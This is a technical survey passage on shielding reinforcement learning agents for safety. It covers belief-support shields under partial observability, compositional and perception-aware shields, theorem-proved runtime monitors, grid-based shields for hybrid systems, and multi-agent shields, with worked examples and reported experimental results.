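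This is because, under a fixed policy, the probability of entering a bad state from belief b is the average of the probabilities from the individual states, weighted by b(s). All the weights in the support are positive, so the average is 0 only if the probability from every state in the support is 0. Similarly, the probability of reaching the goal is 1 only if it is 1 from every state in the support. Changing these weights without making any of them zero therefore doesn't affect whether the first probability is 0 or the second is 1.

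The weights matter when the risk threshold is between 0 and 1. A policy with no risk in one state and a risk of 0.2 in another has an overall risk of 0.1 if both states are equally likely, and 0.18 if the second has probability 0.9.

Every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy still works. But a support can be losing even if the agent could win from each of its states when it knows which one it is in. Suppose a robot that cannot stop or turn back is in one of two corridors that look identical. Both corridors fork. In one, the left branch ends in a pit, and in the other, the right branch does. If the robot could tell the corridors apart, it could always take the safe branch, but without this information either choice might lead to a pit. The shield therefore has to keep the robot out of both corridors until it can tell which one it would enter. The cliff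 car never has this problem, because braking is the safest action in every state.

### Computing a winning region over supports

The computation treats each support as a single state of a new, finite model. An action leads from a support to one new support for each observation that may follow. A support is bad if it contains any bad state, and it is a goal only if all its states are goals. For a rule that only forbids states, the removal rounds of the safety game then remove supports instead of states. For a reach-avoid specification, every remaining support also needs a path to the goal that stays within the region. The shield allows an action only if every support it can lead to is in the region.

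Such a shield keeps the agent out of dead ends, but the agent could still stay in the region forever without reaching the goal. Junges and colleagues prove that a shielded agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any support it visits infinitely often. A policy that gives every allowed action a fixed probability above zero is fair. The theorem does not bound how long the agent takes.

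The number of supports is the main difficulty. If n states produce the same observation, they form 2ⁿ − 1 supports. In the *Obstacle* task, a robot crosses a grid of traps and observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on neither. The 6-by-6 version has 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports, and the 8-by-8 version has 65 states and about 3 × 10¹⁷. Junges and colleagues first gave a model checker a symbolic description of the support model. With 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, the model checker solved only 3 of 12 test problems.

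Their faster method builds up a winning region from small pieces:

1. A logic solver looks for a simple policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone and wins from a support that is not yet in the region.
2. The software adds the supports from which this policy wins.
3. It saves the policy as a shortcut, which later policies may switch to when they reach one of these supports.
4. The search repeats with the shortcuts until the solver finds no new policy.

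A small maze shows why shortcuts help. Three short corridors lead down from a passage. The goal is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and the bottoms of the outer two are bad. Halfway down, all three corridors look the same. An agent that knows it is in an outer corridor has to go up at this point, but once it is in the middle corridor, it has to go down. No policy that uses only the current observation can do both. However, the solver can find a policy that wins from the top corners. With this policy as a shortcut, the agent only has to go up and then switch to it.

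Every region found along the way is a valid winning region, so engineers can stop at any time and have a correct shield, though stopping early makes it stricter. For the 8-by-8 *Obstacle* grid, the software took under a second to find a region of 4.5 billion supports that covered the start. After 30 seconds, the region had grown to about 4 × 10¹⁴ supports. The method finished all 12 problems, each in under 13 minutes. It can miss supports from which the agent can win only by remembering more than the shortcuts allow, although Junges and colleagues report that it found the largest possible regions in their tests.

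### Giving the learner the support or the shield

Carr and colleagues attached these shields to five deep learning methods, including deep Q-networks, PPO and a version of soft actor-critic with recurrent memory. They used six grid tasks from Junges and colleagues, including *Obstacle* and *Evade*, the race to a door against a faster robot. The other four were:

- *Refuel*: a rover has to reach a far corner without running out of energy, with noisy readings of its position and battery.

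- *Avoid*: the agent has to get past patrols that move at uncertain speeds.
- *Intercept*: the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the grid.
- *Rocks*: the agent has to tell valuable rocks from dangerous ones and deliver a valuable one.

The model can help the learner if software adds the current support to the learner's input or if the shield blocks actions. Carr and colleagues tested each method separately and both together. The support alone does not make the agent safe, because it summarises the past and does not show what an action may lead to. Agents that received only the support still broke the rule during training.

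The support helped agents learn, though less than the shield did. In *Obstacle*, a shielded agent without the support needed about 2,000 episodes to learn which situations its observations stood for, while a shielded agent with it learned quickly. Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would allow as input. A shielded agent with only the raw observation did far better, because the unshielded agent still had to learn to choose the allowed actions.

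Partial observability accounted for much of the difficulty. When Carr and colleagues made the full state visible, the simplest policy-gradient method quickly found the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. With partial observations, an unshielded agent in *Avoid* learned to stay in a safe corner, with a return of about −100 instead of the possible 991.

The shield lowered performance when episodes were very short. In *Refuel*, a rover can sometimes reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The shield makes it go back and recharge, so it may not arrive before a short episode ends. This disadvantage disappeared with longer episodes.

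### What survives a partial model

These shields depend only on which transitions are possible, so engineers can compute them without knowing any probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that a reach-avoid shield remains correct if the model has exactly the same possible transitions as the real environment. For a rule that only forbids bad states, the model may also contain transitions that never occur. Extra transitions can only enlarge the support, and an agent that stays safe from a larger support also stays safe from a smaller one.

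Extra transitions in the model can invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal. If a door can open in the model but never opens in reality, the agent may wait in front of it forever.

Both theorems assume that the model describes the observations correctly. Suppose the car is at 9, its possible positions are 9, 10 and 11, and a faulty reading gives "11 or 12". If the model does not include this error, the support shrinks to 11, and the shield allows the car to accelerate.

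### Splitting the model into parts

The number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike, so dividing a model into parts can greatly reduce it. Sixty states that look alike form about 10¹⁸ supports, but four groups of 15 form about 131,000 in total. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu use this idea in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (2025) to compute one small shield for each part of the state space. In *Obstacle*, the parts are the four quadrants of the grid. Each part also includes the states the agent can enter in one step from inside it, and the computation for that part ends there. In a part that doesn't contain the goal, the agent's substitute goal is to leave towards a part closer to the original goal.

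During the run, each small shield tracks the share of the support that lies in its own part. The agent may take only actions that all the small shields allow. The table shows how long the shields took to compute, with a limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Task | States | Whole model | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, 10 by 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| *Obstacle*, 20 by 20 | 401 | Over the limit | 1,605 s |
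| *Evade*, 8 by 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| *Intercept*, 10 by 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| *Intercept*, 16 by 16 | 49,235 | Over the limit | 4,601 s |

The paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its state counts show a smaller gain. In each task, the largest model that the method solved, among those with a listed size, has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest model solved whole.

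Agents with the combined shields never broke the rule. They reached the goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for unshielded agents. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

The paper proves that every run the combined shield allows avoids bad states, but not that the shield always allows at least one action. If the two identical corridors lie in different parts, the small shields together block both branches at the fork. Corsi and colleagues solved the same problem by running the removal rounds again.

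Similar methods can reduce the computation for planners that search ahead during the run. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) computes winning regions for smaller factored models and removes branches of the planner's search tree that leave those regions. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes winning regions as the agent moves, using only the belief supports it can reach within a fixed number of steps.

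### Sensors that can always be wrong

A neural network that reads camera images may, in principle, give any output in any state. A sound model then has to allow every observation in every state, so no observation can rule out a state. The support, which is the set of states the agent might be in, keeps growing until the shield blocks nearly every action. Shields for such sensors therefore have to accept some risk.

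Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the support with a set of likely states. Their example is an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway using a camera and a neural network that estimates its state from the images. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled test images to determine how many candidate states the network must output so that the true one is among them with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if a shield for a fully visible state would allow it in every candidate state.

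The 95% holds only for images like those in the test set. The shield changes which positions the aircraft visits and therefore which images the camera takes, so Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the complete system to future work. They prove a bound for agents that see the state perfectly. If the agent starts in a safe state, never runs out of allowed actions, and every allowed action has a risk of at most λ, its risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The strictest setting in their experiments was λ = 0.1, which gives a bound of 96% over 30 steps.

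One test of the method used a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, with 15 possible states. Larger candidate sets led to fewer failures but more often left the shield with no action to allow. The robot completed more runs at 95% coverage than with a shield that used only the network's single best guess, but fewer at 99% and above because it was stuck so often.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, return to beliefs. They assume known transition probabilities and use labelled data to compute exact binomial intervals for how often the sensor gives each output in each state. Because these are intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The shield allows an action only if, under every such belief, the probability that a full-state shield would allow it is at least β.

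In their worked example, there are two states, and the current state never changes. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 before a new reading arrives. The sensor gives this reading with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore passes with β = 0.5 but not with β = 0.6. A shield based on supports would block it after any number of such readings, because state 2 always remains possible. For the cliff car with a 0.999 probability of being at d = 10, β = 0.99 would allow accelerating.

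Tracking the exact set of possible beliefs soon takes too much computation, because the set's number of corners grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal instead keep a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. These limits include every belief in the exact set, so the shield is at least as strict as one that uses the exact set. If the true sensor probabilities lie within the intervals, every allowed action meets the threshold β. In tests on four tasks, the method and its variants were safer than earlier shields, but the version with probability limits could not handle the largest models. A variant that samples beliefs handled larger models but lacks the same guarantee.

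Like a δ-shield, this method limits the risk of single actions, not of a whole run. Both methods also start from a shield for an agent that sees the state. In the example with two identical corridors, that shield lets the robot enter because an agent that sees the state can pick the safe branch at the fork. If both corridors are equally likely, each branch is safe with probability only 0.5, so the robot has no allowed action at the fork when β is above 0.5.

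## Monitors and fallback controllers for continuous and hybrid systems

The cliff car moves in whole cells and has four speeds. A real car's position and speed vary continuously, while its software changes the acceleration only at certain moments. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches. The switches can come from a controller, as when a car starts to brake, or from the environment, as when a falling ball hits the ground and bounces.

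A hybrid system has infinitely many states, so software cannot check them one by one and remove the losing ones. Engineers can instead write a condition for safe actions and prove it correct with a theorem prover, or divide the states into finitely many cells and solve a safety game over the cells.

### A car that has to stop in time

Suppose a car drives towards a barrier at v = 20 m/s. It can brake at B = 5 m/s² or accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and it chooses between the two at least every T = 0.5 seconds. Its stopping distance is v²/(2B) = 40 metres, so if it is closer than that, it will hit the barrier whatever it does.

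Accelerating requires more room, because the car must still be able to stop after half a second of acceleration:

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the third is the stopping distance from the new speed of 21 m/s. A car that accelerates with 50 metres of room has 39.75 metres left at the next decision step, but needs 44.1 metres to stop.

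Replacing A with another acceleration gives the room that each choice requires.

| Acceleration for the next half second | Room needed |
|---|---|
| −5 m/s² (full braking) | 40 m |
| −2.5 m/s² | 44.84 m |
| 0 | 50 m |
| 2 m/s² | 54.35 m |

### From a theorem to a shield

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same inequality for a train that must stop before a point e on the track. They write the train's controller and physics as a hybrid program built from the following parts.

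| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a := −B | Set the acceleration to −B |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0 | Follow these differential equations for some time while v ≥ 0 |
| α* | Run α any number of times |

The controller, Ctrl, either brakes or accelerates, and it may accelerate only if the inequality holds:

a := −B ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)

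The test after the question mark is called a guard. The physical part, Plant, follows the differential equations for at most T seconds. Differential dynamic logic, a logic for proving statements about hybrid programs, expresses the safety claim as

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

In words, if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, then Safe (x ≤ e) is true after any number of rounds, whichever choices the program makes. Each round can end at any time up to T, so the claim also covers the moments between decisions.

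The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that every round preserves. For the train, this is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, meaning the train can stop by e if it brakes now. The invariant implies x ≤ e because v²/(2B) is never negative. Braking for t seconds lowers the stopping distance by exactly the distance travelled, so the left side stays the same. Accelerating raises the left side, but the guard allows it only if the inequality would still hold after the full T seconds. The invariant corresponds to the winning region in a finite game.

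A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X checks these steps. The proof leaves A, B and T as symbols, so it holds for all positive values. Engineers who fit better brakes only have to change a number in the guard.

The guard then becomes a runtime monitor, a check that runs at every step. If the learner proposes an acceleration that fails the check, the shield replaces it with an action from a fallback controller, which for the train is full braking. The proof also has to show that at least one action always passes the check, and braking does because it has no guard.

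### When reality leaves the model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies such a theorem to a learning agent using two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether the proven controller could have chosen the proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the last step followed the differential equations. For example, if the car braked from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² for half a second, its speed should now be 17.5 m/s and it should have moved 9.375 metres.

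Their method, justified speculative control, repeats the following steps:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the action and the current state.
2. If they fit the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If they do not fit, the agent may choose any action.

The theorem guarantees safety only if the environment always follows the model. Step 3 lifts the restrictions because the proof no longer justifies them once the model has failed. The finite shields of Alshiekh and colleagues also lift their restrictions after such a failure, but they stay permissive for the rest of the run. Justified speculative control restores the restrictions as soon as a step fits the model again.

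The safety guarantee may not return when the assumptions hold again. Suppose the car starts braking 41 metres from a barrier, but the road is icy and it keeps its speed for half a second. It now has 31 metres left and needs 40 to stop. The agent is free to accelerate, but even if the road is dry from then on and the car brakes fully, it will hit the barrier.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method with tabular Q-learning on a simple cruise control task, in which a car follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. They ran each learned policy from about 12,800 starting states, leaving out those in which a crash was unavoidable.

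| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored policy never crashed, but even after 100,000 steps it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. The theorem does not rule out this outcome.

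In a second test, the simulator shifted the relative position by two units on 5% of steps, which the model does not allow. The monitored policies crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, while plain Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model after the model had failed. With shifts on half of all steps, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. With shifts on 5% of steps, the number fell from 3 to 2, which could easily be chance.

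### Changing a model together with its proof

Fulton and Platzer built on this method by using several candidate models, which the shield discards as observations contradict them. Each candidate needs its own safety proof, and writing many proofs by hand is slow, so the 2019 paper describes model updates that change the differential equations, the controller and the proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the guards to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and the new controller keeps away from the whole circle.

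Suppose the engineers do not know whether the car's brakes achieve 5 m/s² or only 2.5 m/s². Until observations rule out the weaker brakes, the car needs 10.25 + 21²/5 = 98.45 metres of room to accelerate from 20 m/s. Accelerating gives no information about the brakes, but braking for half a second shows which kind the car has, because its speed falls by 2.5 m/s with the stronger brakes and 1.25 m/s with the weaker ones.

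In the paper's cruise control experiment, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method with several models had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204 and earned less reward. The engineers had included the correct model in the set they supplied to the first method, but justified speculative control did not have it.

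The proofs also do not fully cover the code used in the experiments. Fulton and Platzer simulated a simplified version of the models that moves in discrete steps, and they translated the monitors into Python by hand. They point to a verified compiler that would remove hand translation as a source of error.

### Guards for agents that learn from images

A guard such as the train's needs numbers for position and speed, whereas an end-to-end learner maps sensor data such as camera images directly to actions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines the two. Its example model describes an infinite set of controllers that keep an agent at position x away from an obstacle at position o throughout the motion, including between decisions. The proven model supplies a guard that restricts the agent's actions but not what the policy network learns from the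 image.

The guard still needs x and o, so an object detector has to find them in the image. The theorem assumes that the detector is correct. If it misses an obstacle, the guard can approve an action that leads to a collision, just as a finite shield fails when it receives a wrong label.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses differential dynamic logic to obtain such guards for a car that must stop before a given point, but notes that engineers could instead take the constraints from temporal logic or from an analysis of reachable states.

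### Proofs with adjustable bounds

A guard that assumes the worst brakes and the steepest track keeps a train safe but slow. Feng and colleagues keep the proof fixed and tighten the bounds in the guard during the run. In one of their train models, the real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The guard uses a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and the proof holds for any correct bounds.

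For the car with 20 m/s, the room needed to accelerate shrinks as the bounds tighten.

| What the shield knows | Guaranteed braking | Room needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| θ between 0.8 and 1.2, φ at most 0.5 | 3.5 m/s² | 76.09 m |
| θ between 0.95 and 1.05, φ at most 0.1 | 4.65 m/s² | 58.15 m |
| θ = 1, φ = 0 | 5 m/s² | 54.35 m |

The invariant must become easier to satisfy as the bounds tighten. Otherwise, a new measurement could turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

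The bounds come from noisy measurements. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a single measurement plus a margin of z·σ is a valid upper bound except with probability ε, where z depends on ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6, so a sensor with σ = 0.1 m/s² needs a margin of 0.56 m/s². Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to 0.11 m/s².

Averaging helps less with a quantity that changes along the track, such as its slope. If the slope's effect on the train changes by at most k per metre, a measurement taken 50 metres back needs an extra margin of 50k. A good estimate therefore uses enough measurements to reduce the noise but not so many that most are from far away. In Feng and colleagues' system, the agent learns an inference policy that decides which measurements to combine and when.

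Each estimate may be wrong with probability ε, and the shield subtracts this ε from a total safety budget. When too little budget remains, the shield keeps its old bounds. The theorem guarantees that the probability of any violation during a run is at most the initial budget. A budget of 10⁻⁷, for example, limits this risk to one in ten million.

This guarantee would fail if the agent could look at several measurements and use only the most favourable one. The inference policy therefore observes which measurements exist but not their values, and it may use each one in only one control step. The theorem also requires the noise to have the assumed distribution and the physical limits, such as k, to be correct.

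The experiments compared the adaptive shield with a version that never updated its bounds and with no shield. The tasks involved a train carrying goods over a hill, a train meeting new tracks, a robot finding a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding an intruder that may or may not follow the rules of a collision avoidance system. The budget was 10⁻³ for all of training in the first task and 10⁻⁷ per episode in the others.

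| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive | Return, fixed bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| New tracks, irregular, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| New tracks, smooth, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with fixed bounds. In the bridge task, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With fixed bounds, it could never learn where crossing was safe. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time because the proofs were finished beforehand and the shield only had to evaluate formulas.

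### Solving a game over a grid

A proof requires someone to find the guard and the invariant. Alternatively, software can find the safe actions, as it does for finite systems. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) divides the state space into equal cells, as Corsi and colleagues do for their robots, and solves the safety game over the cells.

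Their main example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds, the player decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if it is at least 4 metres high. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. It counts as dead if it is within a centimetre of the ground and moves at 1 m/s or less. A controller trained with a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball and 1 for each hit was still unsafe.

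The difficult step is finding which cells an action can reach from a given cell within one control period. This problem is undecidable for general hybrid systems, so no algorithm can solve every case. Reachability tools instead compute a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state, which gives a shield that is sound but stricter than one based on exact reachability.

Brorholt and colleagues use sampling, which is much faster. They place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate each point for one period, and record the cells where the simulations end. For random events, they use the worst case, such as the bounce that loses the most speed, if they know it. The table compares this method with the reachability tool JuliaReach.

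| Method | Cells | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, n = 2 | 900,000 | 1 min 50 s | A test run broke the rule |
| Sampling, n = 4 | 900,000 | 2 min 14 s | No violation in tests |
| Sampling, n = 4 | 3.6 million | 19 min | No violation in tests |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 3.6 million | 24 h 30 min | No shield for the starting state |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 3.6 million | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

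### What sampling costs the guarantee

Simulations can miss a transition. Suppose only a thin slice of a cell contains balls that hit the ground just before the period ends. If no sample lies in that slice, the game lacks the transition to the cells where those balls end up, which makes the model unsound. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot give hard guarantees.

They offer statistical evidence instead. They ran an agent that chose actions at random for a million episodes, with the shield correcting its actions. If no episode breaks the rule, the risk per episode is below about five in a million with 99% confidence. They used a random agent because a trained one may rarely attempt actions that the shield has to correct. But a random agent may also rarely reach the states where a shield fails, whereas a learning agent could be drawn to those states if they lead to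 a high reward.

A voltage converter in the same study shows that passing such a test does not guarantee safety. On a coarse grid, sampling with n = 2 gave a shield that passed the test. With n = 3 and n = 4, the software found additional transitions and concluded that no shield existed for the starting state on that grid. The n = 2 shield existed only because the software had missed some transitions. It may still have been safe in practice, because a coarse grid also allows sequences of transitions that no real trajectory can follow, but the method could not establish this.

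Finer grids gave shields that passed the test at every n. The converter's finest grid had 7 million cells and took 1 hour 19 minutes with n = 4. A cruise control task with 1.5 million cells took up to 36 minutes. An oil pump task with 1.1 million cells took 5 hours 23 minutes. Like the water tank's valve, the pump must keep its setting for a while after a switch.

Brorholt and colleagues also compared adding the shield before training with adding it afterwards. In the cruise control task, the agent trained with a shield had a cost of 6,912. An agent shielded only after training had a cost of 11,371 with random corrections and 10,768 with optimised ones.

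### Choosing better coordinates

A grid of boxes often fits the motion badly. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an object that circles a round obstacle without ever getting closer to it. On a coarse grid of horizontal and vertical positions, every cell contains some state that leads to a losing cell, so the whole grid becomes losing. A grid of angle and radius avoids this problem because the circular path stays in one row.

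For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, 9.81p + v²/2 per kilogram, where p is the height and v the velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball flies, so the ball changes rows in the grid only when it bounces or the player hits it. The second coordinate has to be velocity, because a grid of energy and height put rising and falling balls in the same cell, and every cell became losing.

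The software finds the transitions by mapping each cell back to the original coordinates, applying the system's motion there, and mapping the result forward again. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a safe strategy on the new grid is also safe for the original system, provided the transitions are complete. They sampled the transitions in their experiments, so the safety of the shields they tested still has only statistical support.

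| System | Cells, original grid | Cells, new grid | Time, original grid | Time, new grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The 19 minutes for the ball seem to come from the 2023 study, which reports that time for a grid of 3.6 million cells. The speed-up in a like-for-like comparison is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, but the new grid's advantage is still very large. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a later tool from the same line of work, computed a shield for the ball with 1,300 cells in five seconds and merged the cells into 79 regions, which makes the shield small enough for simple hardware.

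Agents also did better with the new shields. In the satellite task, where the agent collects rewards by visiting target areas, the average return was 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the new one. The original shield had blocked a large safe region around the central obstacle.

The satellite and ball examples required knowing which quantity stays constant. Brorholt and colleagues had no such quantity for the pole, so they ran three rounds of the safety game on a coarse grid and fitted a curve through the middle of the remaining safe area. They then measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This worked for a system with two relevant variables, but they have not yet turned it into a general method.

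### Choosing between a proof and a grid

| | Proof | Grid with reachable sets | Grid with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for engineers | Find a guard and an invariant, and sometimes guide the prover | Write the equations and choose a grid | Supply a simulator and choose a grid and sample count |
| Limit on size | Difficulty of the proof | Number of cells | Number of cells times samples per cell |
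| Claim, if the model is right | Safe at every moment | Safe at every decision | No violation in a large number of test runs |

The number of cells limits grids to a few variables. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, and a drone with three position and three velocity variables has 10¹². Sampling four points per variable for the drone would take 4,096 simulations for each cell and action. Leaving out variables that do not affect the rule helps, as it does in finite models. For example, the shield for the pole ignores the cart's position.

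A formula does not grow in this way, and the train's guard covers every speed and distance at once. Feng and colleagues note that software can always decide the proof obligations if the differential equations have polynomial solutions and the unknowns are plain numbers. Other proofs may need manual work by an expert.

A proven guard is also only as permissive as the controller its designer wrote. The two-action controller forces the car to brake fully with 50 metres of room, although coasting would be safe. A grid shield finds such safe actions automatically, up to the precision of its cells. Earlier researchers had designed a safe strategy for the cruise control task by hand, whereas the grid method produced one directly from the simulator.

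The grid accounts for safety only at the moments when the controller acts, so an object could pass through the corner of an obstacle between two decisions without the game recording it. Engineers can enlarge the obstacles by the distance the object can travel in one period, which makes the shield stricter. Brorholt and colleagues suggest using formal methods to verify the strategies that sampling finds, which would replace the test runs with a proof.

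## Shielding several agents at once

A shield for a single agent assumes that everything else that moves may act in the worst possible way, which is too strict for a group of robots that all run shields. Suppose two robots arrive at a narrow crossing, where each can go or wait, and they collide only if both go. Each shield must assume the other robot might go, so it never lets its own robot cross, and both wait forever. Their engineers could prevent this by deciding beforehand which robot crosses first.

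With several agents, safety depends on the joint action, the combination of what all agents do in the same step. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten robots have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. The number of joint states grows in the same way, so ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have 10²⁰ combinations of positions.

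### One shield for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, keep the safety game and treat the whole team as one player. Their centralized, post-posed shield monitors all the agents. It replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalizes each agent whose action it changed.

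The safety proof for one agent carries over to several, because the only change to the game is a larger set of actions. Convergence is harder to guarantee because each robot's environment includes the other robots, which change as they learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that multi-agent learning lacks convergence guarantees in general, with or without a shield.

Suppose a blue robot stands directly to the left of an orange one in a row of cells. If blue stays and orange moves left, the shield makes orange stay and penalises it. But if the two move towards each other, the shield can reverse either robot's move so that both go in the same direction. Either correction changes only one action, so the rule does not determine which robot's action to change.

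### Local shields that hand agents over

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralized shield for more than two robots in their grid worlds. Their factored shield divides the map into blocks, each with its own precomputed shield for whichever robots are inside, up to a fixed number. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It finds the block each robot is in. If a robot's move would cross a border, the software turns the move into a request to leave one block and join the next.
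2. Each block's shield checks the actions and requests it has received and replaces unsafe ones.
3. A robot crosses the border only if both shields accept its request. Otherwise, it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. Orange wants to move from cell 4 to cell 3, where blue is staying. The right shield allows the move, but the left shield then blocks it, so orange stays in cell 4. A third robot must therefore not move into cell 4 in the same step. The right shield prevents this because its game allows the other side to block any departure.

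The method needs a default action that is always safe, such as standing still for a robot. The cliff car has no such action at speed 3.

The grid experiments used four maps, with two robots that had to reach their targets without colliding. The robots learned by CQ-learning, in which agents take each other into account only where conflicts arise. The table shows averages over ten runs, after 1,000 training episodes. Agents with either kind of shield never collided.

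| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps, no shield | Steps, centralized | Steps, factored | Collisions, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 0.40 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 0.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 0.90 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 0.30 |

The factored shield was slightly slower than the centralized one on every map, possibly because switching between shields can delay a robot.

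Factored shields also worked for four agents learning a navigation task with a deep learning method. Over 20,000 training episodes, the shielded agents never collided, while the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in the other. The unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones in the second layout.

Dividing the map helps only while the agents are spread out. If ten robots gather in one block, that block's shield has to solve a game for all ten. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* describes shields that merge and split as the situation changes. According to Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, such shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety beyond that horizon.

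### Separate lists without communication

Both of these shields require every agent's proposed action before any agent acts. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider this unrealistic in many environments. With their decentralized shields, each agent picks from its own list of allowed actions without communicating, so every combination of picks must be safe.

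| Shield at the crossing | Robot A may | Robot B may | Joint actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Depends on B | Depends on A | 3 |
| Separate lists, A has right of way | Go or wait | Wait | 2 |
| Separate lists, B has right of way | Wait | Go or wait | 2 |
| Each robot expects the worst | Wait | Wait | 1 |

Two separate lists can safely allow at most two joint actions. If both lists contain "go", both robots may go at once. One list must therefore contain only "wait", and its robot has to yield even when the other robot does not move. The loss grows with the number of robots. If ten robots meet at a crossing with room for one, a centralized shield allows eleven joint actions, while separate lists still allow at most two.

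Computing decentralized shields directly is hard and may be undecidable in some cases, so Melcer and colleagues start from a centralized shield. For each of its states and each label, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any safe joint action, and give each agent a list that contains only its own part of it.
2. Go through the agents in random order and consider adding each of their other actions.
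3. Add the action only if every new combination with the other agents' lists is safe.

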